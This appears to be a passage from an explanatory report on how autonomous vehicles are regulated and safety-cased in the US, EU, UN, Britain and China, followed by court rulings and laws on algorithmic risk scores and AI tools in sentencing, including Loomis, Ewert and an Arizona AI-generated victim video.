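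The regulation also calls for tests in simulation, on a track and on public roads. A scenario such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van has 2,000 versions if testers use ten car speeds, five walking speeds, ten distances and four levels of light. A computer can run them all overnight. Track tests can reproduce a few dozen of them with a dummy and show whether the simulation predicts the car's braking correctly. Road tests expose the car to situations that nobody thought to simulate, but testers cannot choose what the car meets or safely arrange a near miss.

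After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems to the authority.

The regulation originally limited each type of vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year across the EU. The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), has begun to lift the limit, starting cautiously with cars that park themselves in a car park, where they move slowly in a limited area. For driverless taxis, the EU limit is tighter than the American one in that it applies even to cars with a steering wheel and pedals, which need no exemption in the United States and have no federal limit.

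### United Nations rules, Britain and China

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. The rules require a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on these measures than on strict tests with pass marks.

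The rules come in two documents because countries work under two treaties. The UN Regulation is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is for members of the other treaty, including the United States and China, and it binds manufacturers in a country only after that country puts it into its own law. ERTICO gives late July 2026 as the date of entry into force, but early 2027 is more likely for the UN Regulation because countries normally have six months to object.

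National decisions can still differ under the rules, since two authorities can read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is reasonable. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, called the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, but it is harder to measure without separate crash rates for careful drivers.

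The British standard may be most useful for judging particular situations. For example, a test could check whether a car slows near a school before any child appears. In 2025, the government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

China has approved individual models for use on specific roads. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved the first two models that can drive themselves in some conditions with a driver ready to take over. Changan's car was allowed to drive itself at up to 50 km/h on listed roads in Chongqing, and Arcfox's at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Driverless taxis operate under separate permits from cities. Restricting a car to listed roads makes its operational design domain easy to enforce, but approval in Beijing gives little evidence about how a car would perform in Chongqing.

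### The engineering standards behind a safety case

Regulators mostly leave the engineering methods to industry standards, which overlap but deal with different causes of harm.

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed sensor or a computer that sends the wrong braking command. Engineers rate each hazard for how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. Together the ratings give a level from A to D. D requires the most rigorous work, whereas the strictest level for aircraft is A. A potentially fatal fault in a common situation rates only B if nearly any driver could control it, but D if there is no driver.

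ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. In Tempe, Uber's sensors and computers worked as designed, but the design discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever the software reclassified her. Engineers who follow this standard look for situations that the design handles badly, fix the design, and then search for situations they have not yet thought of. This search has no natural end, so the company has to decide when it has searched enough.

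ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies these ideas to machine learning. Its topics include whether the training data cover the conditions in which the car will drive, how engineers test a trained network and how they monitor it later. It fills a gap in ISO 26262, whose software methods assume that engineers can trace a requirement to the code that fulfils it.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. Koopman, an automated vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon, led the work on it. Companies have to state their claims, give the evidence and choose measurements that would reveal a false claim once the vehicle is in service. The standard sets no maximum crash rate, so a company can follow it and still set itself a low safety target. Someone therefore has to judge the target as well as the argument for meeting it.

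### A safety case for stopping at school buses

The top claim in this invented branch of a safety case is that the car waits for a stopped school bus until its lights and stop sign are off. Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus and its signals | Recorded and staged encounters, including at night and in rain | Low sun or a parked lorry may hide the signals in ways the tests did not cover |
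| The car waits once it has recognised them | Simulation and track tests of the current software | An update to another part of the software may override the wait |
| A remote assistant will not wrongly send it on | Training records and tests of assistants' answers | A single wrong answer can release the car |
| The company will notice failures in service | Recordings from the cars and complaints from schools | A car that does not recognise a bus will not record that it met one |

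Waymo's school-bus violations in 2025 and 2026 exposed the second and third gaps.

The company also has to decide how reliable the car must be. Suppose its fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses on each of 180 school days. A failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean 180 violations a year. To average no more than one a year, the car could fail only once in 180,000 encounters, and showing this by testing alone would take about 540,000 encounters without a failure.

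No company will stage that many, so the argument has to rest partly on the design. The company could require two assistants to agree before the car moves. If each gave a wrong "No" once in 100 times, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in 10,000. But both would receive the same video, and glare that caused an error in one would probably cause it in the other. Making the car wait until the bus drives off would be safer, though it would occasionally mean a long delay behind a parked bus.

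Safety cases appeal to regulators mainly because a reviewer could find most of these gaps without being able to read the network's weights. Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) quotes the policy analyst Marc Scribner, who argues that fixed performance standards suit driverless vehicles poorly because nobody agrees on the right standard or how to test it. The weakness of a safety case is that the company writes the argument and chooses the evidence. Without an independent reviewer, gaps the company leaves out may stay hidden until the cars are on the road.

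### Approving first or correcting later

The case for the American model is that delay can lead to deaths. At Waymo's current rates, its cars have about 310 fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 100 million miles. Delaying a fleet that would have driven that far in a year would therefore mean about 310 more injury crashes. Engineers also learn things from cars on public roads that no list of scenarios contains, and a company can send a correction to every car within weeks.

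But this argument relies on the record of a company whose cars turned out to be safer than human drivers. A fleet with twice the human crash rate would add about 377 injury crashes over the same distance, and self-certification would let it start operating just as easily. Pedestrians and children getting off buses never agreed to bear the risk of finding out whether a fleet is safe. Critics of the proposed federal changes want companies to show that their cars are safe before the rules are relaxed, according to Infobae.

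Type approval suits a new company with no record because an independent authority checks the car before it goes on the road. It is less clear how much it would have helped with Waymo's school-bus fault, which a software update introduced after years of service. A scenario test with a stopped bus would probably have caught the fault, but only if someone had repeated the test on the new version. European manufacturers must tell the authority about changes that affect an approval, so the system relies on them to recognize which updates do. Europe does not yet have enough driverless traffic to show whether this works.

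The two models are converging. In July 2026, the US transport secretary asked Congress to lift the limits on deployment but also to make safety management systems mandatory. California already combines independent review with a gradual rollout, which seems the better approach for a new system because a small fleet can reveal common faults while few people are at risk. California's approach shares a weakness with Europe's, since a car that passed every stage last year may now be running software that nobody outside the company has examined.

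## What courts and legislatures require of sentencing algorithms

In the United States, state legislatures and courts set the rules for risk scores used in sentencing. Courts usually consider a score only after a defendant has appealed. No national regulator has to approve a score before judges see it, whereas the FAA has to approve new avionics.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement dismissed the other charges but let the judge consider them.

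The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor cited them as a factor in the sentence anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment. Loomis got six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

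He appealed on the ground that the score had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedures. He made three claims:

- He could not tell whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe keeps its method secret.
- The score described a group of people, but he had a right to a sentence based on his own case.
- COMPAS took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could challenge the accuracy of the COMPAS report by checking its 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, and by arguing that other facts showed the scores were wrong. It accepted that a sentence decided by group data would raise a constitutional problem, but reasoned that a judge who weighs the score with other facts can still give an individualized sentence.

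The court found that including sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared him with other men. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Wisconsin judges may consider COMPAS, but they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. It also may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

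These limits are hard to apply. The court also allows judges to use the scores to keep low-risk people out of prison. If two people committed the same crime and only the one with the low score gets probation, the score has in effect determined who goes to prison. A judge can also nearly always find other reasons for a sentence. Loomis's judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He was probably sincere, but he had already seen the score and could not repeat the decision without it.

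### Whether a warning can replace validation

The court also required presentence reports that include COMPAS to carry five written warnings. Most of them describe a problem that someone could fix or at least measure:

| Warning to the judge | What would deal with the problem |
|---|---|
| Northpointe has refused to disclose how it weights the factors and calculates the scores | Disclosure, at least to the defence |
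| The scores identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk person | Nothing; this is true of any risk score |
| Some studies question whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk | Local error rates for each group |
| COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin | A local study, repeated as the population changes |
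| Northpointe designed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing | Evidence about its use in sentencing |

A judge who is warned that a score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction, can only ignore the score or trust it a little less. A validation study estimates the error. For example, if a state followed 300 people with high scores and found that 165 reoffended, the true rate for high scorers in that state would probably be between 49 and 61 per cent. If the rate for high scorers in the national sample was 70 per cent, judges would know that a high score overstates the risk in their state.

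Results from other states were mixed, which made them a poor substitute for local validation. A 2007 report for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. The department's own study in 2010 found that the general score met the conventional standard but the violence score did not. New York found the recidivism score satisfactorily accurate for people on probation.

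ProPublica's work in Broward County showed that this kind of study can be done even when the algorithm is secret. The court told judges that no Wisconsin study existed. It could instead have made one a condition of using COMPAS at sentencing, without asking Northpointe to reveal anything.

In the court's defence, it was deciding one man's appeal and knew little about the software. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "was a significant problem". The justices repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. The majority also said it was in no position to evaluate the research, but by issuing warnings it left that job to trial judges, who have less time for it.

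Even a good validation study cannot show whether one person's score is right. In *Loomis*, the court relied on defendants checking their own answers. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that the court never addressed the fact that Loomis could not see how much each answer counted toward his score.

### A wrong answer in a parole case

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment, though his case concerned parole, not sentencing. Police arrested him at 16 over an armed robbery in which a man died, and he had served 26 years when he came before the parole board in July 2016. Although he had not broken a prison rule in ten years, the board denied him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

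Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) reports that Rodríguez's evaluator had wrongly ticked "yes" on question 19, which asked whether the prisoner appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez could see the mistake but not how much it affected his score, because the weights were secret. So he asked other prisoners to show him their assessments. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. When staff reassessed another prisoner and changed only that answer from "yes" to "no", the man's score fell from 8 to 1.

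The fall from 8 to 1 is strong evidence that the question had a large effect on the score, though it does not prove that Rodríguez's own score would have dropped as far. A prison official agreed in writing that the answer should change. Nobody changed it, and in January 2017 Rodríguez went back to the parole board with the same score. He eventually won parole and left prison in mid-May, according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017).

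He was released with the error still uncorrected, so the score evidently did not decide the outcome by itself, though it may have kept him in prison ten months longer. Both articles are by Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer who opposes trade secrecy in criminal cases, but the board's stated reason and the official's letter support her account.

Rodríguez had the safeguard that the Wisconsin court considered adequate for Loomis, but he still did not get his score corrected. Rudin and colleagues conclude from his case that people need to see both what goes into a score and how the software calculates it.

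Vendors reply that disclosure would let competitors copy their work. A court can reduce that risk by letting only the defence see the method and forbidding it to share the details. Washington Monthly cites STRmix, a DNA analysis program whose developer lets defendants examine the code on those terms and claims more than half of the US market. When a federal judge made New York City hand over the code of its own forensic program, defence experts soon found an undisclosed function likely to help prosecutors. Both programs analyse evidence rather than predict reoffending, but the case for letting the defence look for mistakes is the same.

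### Ewert v. Canada

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada put more of the burden on the authorities. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), was serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. The prison service had considered the results when it set his security level, refused him escorted leave and decided whether to recommend parole.

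Canadian law requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to make its information about prisoners as accurate as possible. Ewert's expert thought the tools were probably less accurate for Indigenous people, but could not say whether the difference was slight or serious. A lower appeal court had ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results.

The Supreme Court held that he had to show only that the service had failed to take reasonable steps to check how well the five tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. The service had known about the concern since 2000 but had done no research on these tools, although it had studied others and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. The court declared, by seven votes to two, that the service had broken the law. The service would have to do the missing research if it wanted to keep using the tools.

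This is a better rule than leaving the proof to the prisoner, because the prison service has the records that a study needs. The rule can also protect the public because, as the court pointed out, a tool that is inaccurate for one group may understate its members' risk as easily as overstate it.

Ewert won because Parliament had written a duty of accuracy into an ordinary statute. The ruling did not find the tools inaccurate or ban them. The two dissenting judges thought the statute only required the service to record the scores correctly. Like Loomis, Ewert lost his constitutional claims, partly because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners.

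### What American laws require

Several states had written risk scores into their sentencing laws by 2016, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Kentucky's judges had to consider the results of a risk and needs assessment. Ohio's corrections department had to choose a single "validated" tool for purposes that included sentencing. Requiring validation offers limited protection unless the law also specifies which population the validation study must cover and how often it must be repeated.

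Some later laws go further, but they apply to decisions before trial. A 2019 Idaho law opens pretrial risk tools to public inspection and gives defendants the right to see all the calculations behind their scores. It also stops developers from using trade secrecy to block a defendant's request for information, a protection Rodríguez needed. A California law from the same year requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years.

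The federal First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review and validate its prison risk tool, PATTERN, every year and to look for unjustified differences between demographic groups. PATTERN helps determine which prisoners can use credits to move to supervision or home confinement early. Judges do not use it to set sentences, but yearly checks would be just as useful for a sentencing score, since the people who come before the courts change over time.

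### An AI-generated victim in Arizona

Generative AI, which runs on neural networks, has influenced at least one American sentence, through a video rather than a risk score. In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother forgave Horcasitas. She told Gault that she had written the words herself (*Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, 2026).

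The judge said he loved the video and called it genuine. He imposed a sentence of 10.5 years, although prosecutors had asked for nine. ABC15's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* describes 10.5 years as the presumptive term, the law's normal starting point.

On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* that the court did not object to real footage of Pelkey, the victim. The court found the AI-generated part of the video unreliable because it presented statements his sister had imagined as if they were his own. The video opened with a statement that AI had recreated him, but the court held that this did not solve the problem.

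The Arizona court therefore had less confidence in disclosure than the Wisconsin court had in its warnings. One reason is that researchers can test a risk score against what people later do, but nobody can check what a dead man would have said. The Wisconsin court also accepted the judge's statement that COMPAS had not affected the sentence. The Arizona court could not determine exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but still found that the judge had relied on it and that this made the hearing unfair.

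The defence also argued that it had no real chance to answer the video, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. The family's lawyers replied that Arizona law does not require victims to disclose their statements in advance. Pelkey's sister told Gault that the judge spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once. She is prepared to read the same words aloud at any new hearing, which would make it clear whose words they are. Prosecutors are appealing to the Arizona Supreme Court, as KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) reported, so the ruling may not stand.

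### Software that recommends sentences

Some courts in Asia have used AI to suggest the sentence itself. In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began testing a tool for drug possession and rape cases. Its developer built it from cases decided between 2014 and 2019. Judges could reject its suggestions, and they followed about a third of those examined by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy institute. Software that learns from past cases may be called AI whether it is a neural network or a much simpler statistical model.

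A tool like this predicts the sentence a judge would usually give, while COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Testing it against past sentences would show how well it imitates judges, but not whether those sentences were fair.

Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the courts, introduced an AI sentencing information system in 2023 to help judges look up sentences in similar cases. Chinese courts also use software that finds similar cases and suggests sentences. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI may assist judges but must not decide cases for them.

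Judges can also consult a chatbot on their own initiative. In 2023, a judge in India's Punjab and Haryana High Court asked ChatGPT, a neural network, how courts treat bail when an attacker has acted with cruelty. He quoted its answer in an order refusing bail, but said it was not an opinion on the merits of the case.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published voluntary guidelines for AI in courts in December 2025. They call for human oversight and for systems that outsiders can audit.

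The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges to interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Developers of such systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, state how accurate the system is and allow people to oversee it. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act is not meant to apply to software that only follows rules written by people, so a risk score based on a simple points checklist could escape the duties even if it influenced a sentence as much as a neural network would.
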